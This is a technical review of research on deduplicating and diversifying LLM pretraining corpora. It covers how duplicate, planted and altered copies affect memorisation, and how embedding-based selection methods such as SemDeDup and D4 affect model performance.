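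Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much these models had memorised by prompting each one with the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checking whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The largest model trained on the original Pile did so for 1.62% of sequences. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile memorised only a slightly smaller share of their data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half-epoch may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

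Biderman and colleagues also found that deduplication had no clear benefit for the Pythia models' general performance, which agrees with earlier work on a related model but not with most other studies. One explanation they offer is that the builders of the Pile had deliberately included some sources more than once, so removing those copies may have undone a useful choice. Another is that deduplication helps mainly when the duplicates are poor text. They found no evidence that the second pass harmed the models' benchmark scores.

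### Why the effect is large in one study and slight in another

Part of the difference comes from how copying is measured, as the size of the reduction varies even for the same pair of C4 models. Removing repeated passages reduced copying fourteenfold in unprompted text, sixfold after prompts from duplicated documents, threefold for sequences with fewer than 35 copies, and not at all for sequences with more than about 100.

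Deduplication is likely to reduce copying most in unprompted text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that copying in such text rises steeply with the number of copies in the training data. A few heavily duplicated templates can therefore account for most of the copying, and removing them lowers the total sharply. The Pythia test instead prompts the model with each training sequence once, so a template counts only in proportion to its number of copies. It also accepts matches of 32 tokens, whereas Lee and colleagues required 50. A model can more easily produce shorter matches without having memorised anything, and deduplication does not reduce the number of those matches.

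The extra half-epoch probably explains less. In the C4 experiment, a second epoch raised the unprompted copying rate of the model trained without near-duplicate documents from 0.189% to 0.264%, still only about a seventh of the original model's 1.926% after one epoch. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel measured a stronger effect, in which doubling the epochs tripled the rate. If that holds for smaller increases, going from one epoch to one and a half would nearly double the rate, which is far too little to cancel a tenfold reduction. The extra pass also repeated the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the training software joined documents together and cut them into sequences of fixed length (*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, 2024).

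The strictness of the removal may matter more. A threshold of 0.87 misses some pairs that a threshold of 0.8 would catch, and comparing whole documents leaves in place any passage that recurs in otherwise different ones, such as a software licence at the top of a thousand different programs. There is direct evidence that such repetition remained. Prashanth and colleagues studied models trained on the deduplicated Pile and found that most memorised sequences had at least six duplicates. Eichin and colleagues counted copies in the deduplicated Pile itself and also found memorised 32-token passages that occurred more than five times.

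However, removing near-duplicate documents from C4 also left repeated passages in the training data, and the model's copying still fell tenfold. Removing whole documents can therefore be enough when much of the copied text comes from near-identical pages, as in C4. The Pile also contains books, software and other material, so more of its repetition may be in passages shared by otherwise different documents.

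The amount of text removed poorly predicts how much memorisation will fall. Removing near-duplicate documents cut 2% of C4's tokens and 38% of the Pile's, yet memorisation fell much more for C4. Much of the text removed from the Pile may have been extra copies of sources that its builders had chosen to repeat. Removing one extra copy of a long book cuts many tokens, but it probably reduces recitation less than removing thousands of copies of a short advertisement.

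No one has isolated any of these explanations, because the C4 and Pythia experiments differ in corpus, measure, training length and method of removal. More recent deduplication still leaves some copies behind. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu and Dolma among aggressively deduplicated corpora, but warns that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates remain in such training data.

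### Costs to factual knowledge

Lee and colleagues did not investigate the drawbacks of deduplication. They treated all long matches as undesirable, whether the text was a phone number, a common phrase or a quotation that people might want a model to know.

Perplexity might not reveal a loss of factual knowledge, because it averages over every token, and the date or name that answers a question may be only one or two tokens in a page of several hundred. A model could forget many such details with little change in its perplexity.

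Removing repeated passages could also remove attributions, a risk that Lee and colleagues mention but did not measure. Text that credits a source often recurs across documents, so the program may delete it while keeping the content it credits. A model could then learn a statement without learning who made it.

Deduplication could make a model less accurate on questions about some facts, because the model sees those facts less often. The Pythia project provides some evidence for this. In its models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on a task became correlated with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data, but only after about 45% of training. However, the correlation does not separate the effect of repeated copies from that of independently written sentences, and deduplication removes only the copies. The loss of accuracy would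 be small if models learn facts mainly from varied wording, and larger if exact copies help as much.

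## Planting copies to measure what each one adds

To isolate the effect of copies, researchers can insert chosen texts into a training corpus, each a set number of times, and train a model on it. They then compare how well the model remembers those texts with how well it remembers similar texts that they left out, or with how well a second model remembers the same texts without having seen them. Because the researchers assign the number of copies at random, texts with 256 copies are on average no simpler than texts with none, so a difference in memorisation reflects the copies. Researchers couldn't be sure of this when they relied on text that the web had already duplicated.

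Another problem with natural duplicates is that the corpus may also contain slightly altered versions of them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one version with no more than four tokens changed, and about a tenth had more such versions than exact copies. A study that counts only exact copies will attribute the altered versions' effect to the exact copies. Researchers who plant text can largely avoid this by first deleting anything in the corpus that matches it.

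### The Hubble models

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models for this purpose. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. Each combination of model and dataset size has a standard version and one whose training data included planted text.

The planted texts were court cases, chats, invented biographies, benchmark questions with their answers, and passages from Project Gutenberg books and recent Wikipedia articles. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They deleted 7,540 web documents that matched a planted text, then inserted each copy between two ordinary documents. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. Models trained with the planted text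 included did as well on general tests as the standard models.

The number of copies needed to affect a model's results depended on the text and the test. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question and its answer was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks, including PopQA, which tests factual knowledge. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on it, but exact recitation increased only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the other details, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name.

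Copies were harder to detect in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues compared its loss on planted passages from little-read books with its loss on similar passages they had left out. A passage planted once had the lower loss 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was 56% for four copies, 73% for 16 and 99.6% for 64.

Memorising answers rarely helped models with other questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, models trained on planted multiple-choice questions became less accurate on fill-in-the-blank versions of the same questions as the number of copies rose.

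Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings recalled more when given only a name than the one trained on identical copies. This suggests that developers can remove exact copies with little loss of factual knowledge if other wordings of the same facts remain. However, the model still failed to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training on paraphrases of them.

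### Whole chapters and a whole test

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, planted much longer texts, 8,192-token excerpts from Project Gutenberg books. They trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, 98% of it educational web text, and used 500 different excerpts for each copy count from 1 to 128. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table shows the longest continuation that a model reproduced without an error and, in brackets, how many excerpts it did this for.

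| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With 128 copies, the largest model could recite about half of the excerpts almost to the end. No model recited even 50 tokens with fewer than eight copies.

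The models had still learned something about the rarer excerpts. As the number of copies rose from one to eight, the largest model's perplexity on the true continuation fell from 16.1 to 3.4, although the text it generated matched the book hardly better than an unrelated passage would. The model therefore started to learn the text at far fewer copies than it needed to recite it, as with Hubble's Wikipedia passages.

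Copy count also mattered less when the repeated text came later in the excerpt. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text from other books. Even after training on 128 copies of the remainder, the largest model did not reproduce it verbatim, although its perplexity on that text was only 3.6. Depth alone is probably not the reason, because Hubble's models memorised planted texts that also appeared at varying depths in the training sequences. However, those texts came right after a document separator, and the repeated parts of the book excerpts did not.

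In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted from 0 to 3,162 complete copies of the MATH test, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in the training text of language models. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved. The share rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached its ceiling at the highest counts. One hundred copies is a lot for models this small. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the approximately 7 billion tokens the largest model trained on.

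The models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies of the originals it was trained on.

Loss responded to far fewer copies than the score did. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test solutions with the formula

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)},$$

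where C is the amount of computation used in training and R is the number of copies. C<sub>0</sub> and α are fitted constants for each R, and E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows. With no copies the estimated floor was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.035. A single copy took almost every model below 3.594. If the formula holds, no amount of additional computation on the clean corpus could have achieved the same loss.

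This seems to conflict with Hubble, where one copy of a book passage was barely detectable. Part of the difference is probably frequency, since the MATH test appeared once in at most 7 billion tokens and the book passage once in 500 billion. The loss figures from Schaeffer and colleagues also combine memorisation with more general learning. A model that trains on one copy of MATH learns what competition solutions look like, which should lower its loss on similar problems it has never seen. Hubble separates the two effects because the same model saw some passages from a source and not others, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues planted every problem in the test. Their floor of 3.594 is also an extrapolation from five small models.

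### The size of the rest of the corpus

Hubble's two corpora contained the same planted texts with the same copy counts, so each text's share of the larger corpus was a fifth of its share of the smaller one. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly with copy count in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Schaeffer and colleagues also saw it when they kept the number of MATH copies fixed and extended training with up to 15 times as much fresh web text. For models that had seen many copies, the loss on the test rose as they trained on more fresh text.

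Forgetting between copies is a likely cause. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each of which received the planted text during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the model learned the texts but had forgotten them by the end of training. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than it did when the copies were spread throughout. In a larger corpus, more unrelated text separates one copy from the next, so the model has longer to forget.

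Duan and colleagues found no such steady forgetting, perhaps because altered versions of their passages elsewhere in the corpus kept refreshing the model's memory of them. Hubble deleted matching documents, which made such refreshing unlikely. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training, but developers can do this only with text they have already identified as sensitive.

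Dilution also works in reverse. If a developer cuts a corpus but keeps a particular text, that text becomes a larger share of what remains. Suppose the text has c copies, of which the developer keeps k, while keeping a fraction r of the whole corpus. Its frequency then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{k}{c\,r}.$$

If a corpus is cut to 20% of its size and the only page containing a particular phone number survives, the number's share of the corpus rises by a factor of 1 / (1 × 0.2) = 5. This is the same as the size ratio between Hubble's two corpora. The phone number becomes more exposed even though nobody has added a copy.

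Deduplication can make a text more frequent in the training data even when it removes copies of that text. Li and colleagues kept 22.4% of their web documents after removing exact duplicates. If the number of tokens fell in the same proportion, a page that went from 100 copies to one became about 22 times rarer, but a page that went from two copies to one became 2.2 times more frequent. Pages cut to one copy became more frequent if they started with up to four copies, and rarer if they started with five or more. In C4, removing near-duplicate documents cut only 2% of the tokens, so the frequency of other documents hardly changed. That fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that deduplication didn't change how often the model copied documents that had no duplicates. In the Pile, deduplication made each remaining document about 1.6 times more frequent, which may be one reason the Pythia models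 benefited so little.

These factors describe frequency, and memorisation may not change in exact proportion to it. Hubble compared two corpus sizes, which is enough to show the direction of the effect but not that five times as much other text cancels five times as many copies. Its larger corpus also came with a longer training run. If a developer cuts a corpus to a fifth and trains on it for five epochs, the model is trained on the phone number five times in a run of the original length. Hubble did not test this case.

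### Copies with altered wording

All the copies of a planted text so far were identical, apart from the reworded biographies and questions. In a later study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a model learns from copies with some of the wording changed, which they call fuzzy duplicates. They proceeded as follows:

1. Generate 200 sequences of 100 tokens with a language model, and choose half of them at random for planting.
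2. Make nine altered versions of each chosen sequence, for example by replacing ten tokens at random positions, and insert them with the original into a public-domain book.
3. Train an existing model further on these books, and measure how reliably its predictions distinguish the planted sequences from the unplanted ones.
4. Repeat the training with one to ten exact copies of each sequence, and find the number that gives the same reliability.

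The result is the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ, the fraction of an exact copy that each altered version is worth. The value is 1 if the version is worth as much as an exact copy and 0 if it adds nothing.

With ten of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 across the models tested, and it was still 0.13 to 0.19 with half of them replaced. Inserting tokens lowered ρ less than replacing them did, and ρ was 0.83 when one random token separated each 20-token stretch from the next. Changing the order of the tokens had a larger effect, as reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs lowered ρ to about 0.53.

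The models responded mainly to shared wording. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, ρ was 0.54 when ten tokens were replaced with random ones and 0.65 when the replacements suited the context. Keeping the text sensible therefore added only 0.11, and replacing five more tokens with suitable ones lowered ρ to 0.52. Full paraphrases gave lower values of 0.13, 0.21 or 0.34, depending on which model wrote them, and ρ was higher for the paraphrases that kept more of the original phrases.

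Hubble's results on reworded biographies can be reconciled with this because the two tests measure different kinds of memory. Shilov and colleagues tested whether the model recognised one particular wording, whereas Wei and colleagues tested whether it could supply a fact. A paraphrase can add little to memory of the wording but a good deal to memory of the fact. Shilov and colleagues also caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning, which would fit Kazdan and colleagues' finding that stronger models treat a translation more like a repeat.

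The values of ρ let us estimate an effective copy count. Suppose a corpus contains a 100-token tenancy notice once in its original form and eight times in altered forms. The table uses the ρ values for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Version of the notice | Number of texts | ρ | Equivalent exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ten tokens replaced | 4 | 0.65 | 2.60 |
| Fifty tokens replaced | 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
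| Close paraphrase | 2 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Total | 9 | | 4.66 |

An exact search would find one copy, but the model would memorise the notice about as well as if it had seen between four and five copies. This sum assumes that the effects of different kinds of alteration add up. Shilov and colleagues did not test that, because each of their experiments used only one kind.

### Altered copies that survive deduplication

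A few changes are enough to hide a copy from a program that removes repeated passages of 50 tokens. In their earlier study, Shilov and colleagues spread four replacements evenly through each 100-token sequence. The longest run that any two versions shared was about 41 tokens on average, too short for such a program to find. The model still memorised the sequences nearly as well as exact copies. A planted sequence looked more familiar than an unplanted one 86% of the time, compared with 90% for ten exact copies and 59% for a single copy.

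Text like this is common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents, discarding almost half of the original data. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times. The researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions. Scaling up from that sample, they estimated that each sequence had an average of about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few details.

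They then estimated how many versions would remain after removing every one that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original. About 2,500 versions per sequence remained within 20 edits of the original, and about 6,000 within 30. At those distances ρ was above 0.3, so the 2,500 versions would be equivalent to at least 750 exact copies. This may help explain why a model trained on C4 without repeated passages could still reproduce sequences that had hundreds of copies before deduplication. A stricter rule, such as removing any shared run of 20 tokens, would catch more of these versions but also cut more useful text from the middle of documents.

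The 100 sequences are not typical, because Shilov and colleagues chose text with many exact copies. They don't expect a random passage to have many altered versions.

### Differences from natural duplicates

Hubble's planted copies were identical, complete and scattered at random, whereas natural copies often differ slightly, and other pages may quote or discuss the text. To test whether such discussion affects memorisation, Wei and colleagues compared passages from popular and little-read books, assuming that people write more about the popular ones. The 1-billion-parameter models memorised both equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised the passages from popular books only slightly better.

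The values of ρ were measured under more artificial conditions. Shilov and colleagues put all ten versions of a sequence into one book, and the whole training set was only 8.8 million tokens, so the versions were much closer together than they would be in pretraining. With less time to forget between versions, a model may combine them more easily. The invented text is less of a concern, because ρ fell similarly with the number of edits when they used real sequences from SlimPajama.

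All these models are small by present standards, and even Hubble's 500 billion training tokens are a thirtieth of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Larger models memorise text from fewer copies, but larger corpora dilute each copy. A biography with 16 copies in Hubble's smaller corpus of 100 billion tokens would need 2,400 copies to be equally frequent in 15 trillion, though a much larger model might memorise it from far fewer.

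## Experiments that select for diversity

A corpus can contain few repeated passages and still be unbalanced, for instance if it includes ten thousand separately written recipes for banana bread. Diversification thins out similar documents like these by comparing embeddings instead of wording. In experiments since 2023, models trained on the thinned text have usually done better on tests than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Researchers have hardly studied how thinning affects memorisation.

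### SemDeDup and prototype pruning

SemDeDup, the method that Abbas and colleagues introduced, drops documents that lie too close to another one. It works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for each document.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a procedure that places a chosen number of centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its documents, and repeats.
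3. Compare the documents within each cluster. Wherever two are closer than a set distance, keep only one.

Comparing documents only within clusters avoids most of the comparisons. Comparing every pair among 600 million documents would take 1.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons. If the documents were split evenly into 11,000 clusters, it would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 11,000 times fewer. However, this method misses similar documents in different clusters.

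Armingaud and Besançon (2025), in *ManufactuBERT*, applied SemDeDup to web text about manufacturing, with 1,000 clusters and a distance threshold of 0.15. SemDeDup and MinHash together removed about 80% of the 21 million documents. They then trained an existing model further on the corpus before and after deduplication. Training on the deduplicated corpus took a third less time and produced a model slightly better at finding technical terms (an average score of 82.63 against 82.45). The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SemDeDup from that of MinHash.

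Prototype pruning comes from research on images in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022). It also clusters the embeddings, but it ranks items by distance from the nearest centre and discards the closest first. An item near a centre is typical of its cluster, like a standard recipe for banana bread, and usually has many similar items around it. The items that remain are less typical, such as a recipe with a long digression on the chemistry of baking soda. Prototype pruning can therefore discard typical documents that SemDeDup would keep because no two are too close together, and it can keep duplicates that are far from a centre.

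### How D4 combines them

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found that some clusters of web text consisted almost entirely of pages from one template, such as automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes, even after MinHash deduplication. This was a problem for prototype pruning because k-means wasted centres on these dense groups, and a document's distance from such a centre measured how much it differed from a template rather than how typical it was of a subject.

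Their method, D4, therefore runs SemDeDup, clusters the remaining documents again, and runs prototype pruning on the new clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 100 nearly identical hotel pages and 10 travel articles. Its centre lies among the hotel pages, so if prototype pruning alone were set to keep about a third of the documents, it would keep the 10 articles and 27 hotel pages. If SemDeDup first reduces the hotel pages to one, the new centre lies among the articles, and prototype pruning removes the most typical articles instead. When Tirumala and colleagues skipped the second clustering, perplexity was significantly worse.

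The retention ratio of the whole method is the product of the ratios at its two pruning steps:

$$R = R_{\text{dedup}} \times R_{\text{proto}} = 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.25.$$

SemDeDup would keep 450 million of 600 million documents, roughly the size of the corpus, and prototype pruning would then keep 150 million of those. The ratio is based on documents, so the share of tokens kept may differ.

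Tirumala and colleagues chose both ratios by trial, one at a time, because they lacked the computing power to test combinations, according to the paper's appendix. They wanted SemDeDup to remove templates and little else, so they looked for the lightest pruning that generally improved perplexity across their validation sets, which was a ratio of 0.75. They then varied the second ratio, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens at each setting. An overall ratio of 0.25 gave the best results.

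Every model in that sweep trained on the same number of tokens, so a lower ratio meant choosing from a larger source. At 0.25, the source was four times the size of the training set. The sweep therefore doesn't show that a developer with a fixed collection should discard three-quarters of it. D4 also kept improving as the source grew, so 0.25 was the best setting tested but may not be the best possible.

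### Results from 2023

Tirumala and colleagues then used the 0.25 setting to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. It needed about 20% fewer steps to reach the final perplexity of a model trained on randomly chosen text, and its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was 2% higher. The shorter training saved about 4,300 GPU hours. Computing the embeddings for the 400-billion-token source took 888 GPU hours, so the net saving was about 3,400.

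The 6.7-billion-parameter comparison used only one run of each kind. The smaller models, each trained three times, also benefited, and the saving grew with model size. But the largest model is small by present standards, and its training set was a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens developers now use.

In another experiment, they fixed the source at 40 billion tokens, so that selecting less text meant repeating it. The models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the perplexities are averages over text from outside the web crawls.

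| Training data | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 billion tokens | 1 | 16.27 |
| 20 billion tokens, chosen at random | 2 | 16.39 |
| 20 billion tokens, chosen by D4 | 2 | 16.10 |

Two epochs on selected text beat one epoch on everything. The improvement of 0.17 is about 1%, but it is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Two epochs on random text did worse than one, so repetition itself didn't cause the improvement. When Tirumala and colleagues held the selection method constant, fresh text did at least as well as repeated text, and the advantage of D4 disappeared as the number of epochs approached five.

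### Worse predictions on ordinary web text

Selection had the opposite effect on held-out text from web crawls. SemDeDup, prototype pruning and D4 all raised perplexity on the validation sets from C4, Common Crawl and the source corpus.

To find out why, Tirumala and colleagues located the nearest training document to each validation document in the embedding space. Web validation documents had much closer neighbours than documents from sources such as books or film subtitles. In C4, the validation documents with the closest neighbours were the easiest to predict before training data was selected, and selection worsened predictions on them the most. Deduplication had a similar effect in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

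Which result matters more depends on what the model is for. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, those with lower perplexity on web text were slightly less accurate on the language tasks, while those with lower perplexity on a collection of instructions with answers were more accurate. Tirumala and colleagues therefore gave the web results less weight. However, a model that is worse at predicting ordinary web pages may have learned less of their content, including facts that the 16 tasks don't cover.

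### Ranking by difficulty and by memorisation

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, selected text by how an existing model responded to it. They divided 7.6 billion tokens of web text into passages of 2,048 tokens and ranked the passages in three ways:

- **Perplexity** measures how well the existing model predicts the passage.
- **EL2N** measures the average size of the model's prediction errors early in training.
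- **Memorisation score** is the share of 32 tokens that the model reproduces correctly after a prompt of the preceding 32.

For each ranking, the researchers kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the passages, taken from the top, middle or bottom, and used them to train new models with 124 million parameters.

The best results came from keeping passages in the middle of the perplexity range, as ranked by a 52-billion-parameter model. Keeping the middle 50% improved perplexity on held-out text by 0.97% over keeping everything, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Both did better than keeping 70%. Keeping the passages easiest to predict gave poor results. Every model trained on about 33 billion tokens, so one that received 30% of the text went through it more than 14 times. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of selection and repetition.

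Marion and colleagues tested their models on text from the same web crawl, where D4 had made predictions worse. The results may disagree because the two methods remove different text. D4's prototype pruning discards typical documents and keeps unusual ones. Marion and colleagues kept the middle of the perplexity range, which removes both the strangest and the most predictable passages, so the remaining text may be closer to ordinary web text.

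Ranking by memorisation was less useful. The best version kept the 70% of passages the existing model had memorised least, but no version beat training on everything. Results were similar to random pruning. This may be because models memorise only a small share of their training text. Once the heavily memorised passages are gone, most of the others have similar low scores, so the ranking is close to arbitrary.

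Marion and colleagues used the score to decide what to remove but did not measure how much the new models memorised, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning reduces memorisation.

### Selecting for quality and diversity together

Thinning a dataset by position in an embedding space ignores document quality. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) found that diversity-based methods removed good and bad documents equally. Its own method learns by trial and error which documents to keep, using a combined measure of quality and diversity. Even so, the diversity measure could favour extremely poor text, such as spam and garbled pages, because it is unusual, so this text had to be removed before selection began.

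Selecting only for quality can make training data less diverse. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, scored web text for qualities such as coherence, depth and educational value. Models trained on the 100 billion tokens with the highest scores did worse than models trained on a sample from a larger, lower-scoring pool. The top-scoring documents were also closer together in an embedding space, so He and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of diversity.

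Many of the 11 scores were correlated, so adding them up rewarded the same kind of page several times. He and colleagues used principal component analysis to turn the scores into combinations that vary independently, then took the best documents on each of four combinations. Fewer than 2% of the documents chosen for one combination were also chosen for another. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the selected documents scored about 3 percentage points higher, averaged over five tests, than one trained on random text.

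*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the general principle as choosing a set of documents instead of scoring each one alone. For example, two excellent explanations of photosynthesis may both deserve a high score, but the second adds less once the first is in the set.

*Spokes* (2026) compared selecting text for quality with selecting it for diversity. Selecting for diversity alone beat random sampling, and selecting for both did best overall, even though the chosen text had a lower average quality score than text selected for quality alone. On one corpus, diversity helped more with common-sense reasoning, while quality filtering helped more with tests of knowledge such as MMLU.

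To build their corpus, CuraWeb, Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which left 7.97 billion documents, and then semantic duplicates, which left 6.42 billion. They sampled from these using a score weighted 60% for the value of the content and 40% for diversity. The diversity score was lower for documents in crowded clusters and higher for documents in clusters far from the others.

Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, averaged 48.07% on ten tests with CuraWeb and 46.25% with DCLM, the best of the other corpora. On MMLU, CuraWeb led the next best corpus by 6.6 points. Much of this improvement could come from better filtering, but scores also fell when Li and colleagues left out semantic deduplication or replaced weighted sampling with uniform sampling.

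The final corpus was less evenly spread across 26 broad subjects than the one before sampling. Li and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which fell from 4.417 bits after semantic deduplication, equivalent to about 21 equally common subjects, to 4.295 bits, or about 20 subjects, after filtering and sampling for valuable content. FineWeb-Edu, whose builders selected text for educational quality, had an entropy of 3.733 bits, or about 13 subjects.

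### Errors in the embeddings

All the methods that use embeddings assume that documents with nearby embeddings have similar content, which is often false. D4 took each document's embedding from its last token, so documents with similar endings tended to cluster together. Tirumala and colleagues warn that unrelated Wikipedia articles might cluster if they all ended with the same email address.

The D4 paper also tested embeddings from models designed to compare sentences, which read only the first few hundred tokens of a document. These embeddings improved results for small language models but worsened them at 6.7 billion parameters. With these embeddings, D4 removed a disproportionate number of long documents, possibly because the embedding models had been trained on little text of that length.

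Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of documents with similar embeddings were true duplicates. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not. Between 0.90 and 0.92, 85% were not. Technical documents are especially likely to be mistaken for duplicates, because they share specialised vocabulary even when they discuss different things.

To reduce these errors, Li and colleagues required several matches before removing a document. A match above 0.99 counted for 8 points and weaker matches for fewer, and they removed a document only if its total exceeded 10. This lowered the error rate to 28% in the highest range and 44% in the lowest, so semantic deduplication still discards many documents that are not duplicates.

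### Duplicates that depend on the model

Even a perfect embedding would not be enough to identify redundant documents, because redundancy also depends on the model being trained. Kazdan and colleagues found that the gradients of a text and its translation are more alike in more capable models. This similarity developed during training and appeared sooner in larger models.

Larger corpora contain more texts with close neighbours, too. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million deduplicated educational web documents, drew subsets of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. If N documents were spread evenly through a space of d dimensions, the average gap (one minus the similarity) would shrink in proportion to N<sup>−2/d</sup>. The real gap followed such a curve at moderate sizes but shrank much faster in subsets of more than about 10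 million documents. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, this faster shrinkage began at about 1 million.

Some of this acceleration may come from ordinary near-duplicates that survived deduplication. If a document has one leftover near-copy among the 190 million, a subset of 1 million has a 0.5% chance of including that copy, but a subset of 100 million has a 53% chance. Close neighbours would then become common only in large subsets, even if few documents were true paraphrases.

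Kazdan and colleagues combined the two trends in a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent documents that would provide as much training signal as n partly redundant ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}.$$

K is the number of distinct meanings in the source, which are all equally common in the simplest case. ρ is the correlation between the gradients of two differently worded documents with the same meaning, after subtracting the direction common to all text. ρ is 0 if the model treats the documents as unrelated and 1 if it treats them as identical.

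The formula follows from a standard result about averages. The average of n independent gradients, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. Here, any two documents share a meaning with probability 1/K, and their gradients then have covariance ρσ². Each document can form a pair with n − 1 others, so the variance rises to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\rho\,\frac{n-1}{K}\right).$$

Setting this equal to σ²/n<sub>eff</sub> gives the formula. For 100 million documents with 10 million distinct meanings, (n − 1)/K is almost exactly 10.

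| ρ | Calculation | Effective documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million / 1 | 100 million |
| 0.1 | 100 million / (1 + 0.1 × 10) | 50 million |
| 0.5 | 100 million / (1 + 0.5 × 10) | 16.7 million |
| 1 | 100 million / (1 + 1 × 10) | 9.1 million |

The same corpus is therefore equivalent to 50 million independent documents for a model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 17 million for a more capable one with ρ = 0.5. Adding more documents with the same meanings cannot raise this number above K/ρ, which is 100 million for the weaker model and 20 million for the stronger one.

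This affects how much a developer loses by thinning the data. Suppose the developer keeps one document for each meaning, 10 million in all. These documents don't overlap, so the effective number is 10 million for both models. The weaker model loses four-fifths of its effective data, and the stronger one loses two-fifths. A retention ratio that suits one model may therefore be too low for a less capable one. The values of ρ here are illustrative, and the formula describes the average gradient at one moment in training, not everything a model learns over the run.

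Nobody knows K in practice, but Kazdan and colleagues show how to estimate it from embeddings. Suppose the documents in a sample of 1 million have an average similarity of 0.80 to their nearest neighbour, and this average would be 0.75 without repeats. If repeats have a similarity of 1, then a fifth of the documents have a repeat in the sample ((0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.2), and K is about 1 million / −ln(1 − 0.2), or 4.5 million. Reworded texts would have a similarity below 1, which researchers would have to measure on known examples such as translations.

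To see how limited variety affects training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but caused a growing increase in loss in larger ones. They fitted the relative increase with

$$\Delta \approx a\,C^{\beta}K^{-\gamma},$$

where C is the computation used in training, K the size of the pool, and a, β and γ fitted constants. The resulting predictions of loss were off by 0.77% on average, or 0.90% when they estimated K from embeddings.

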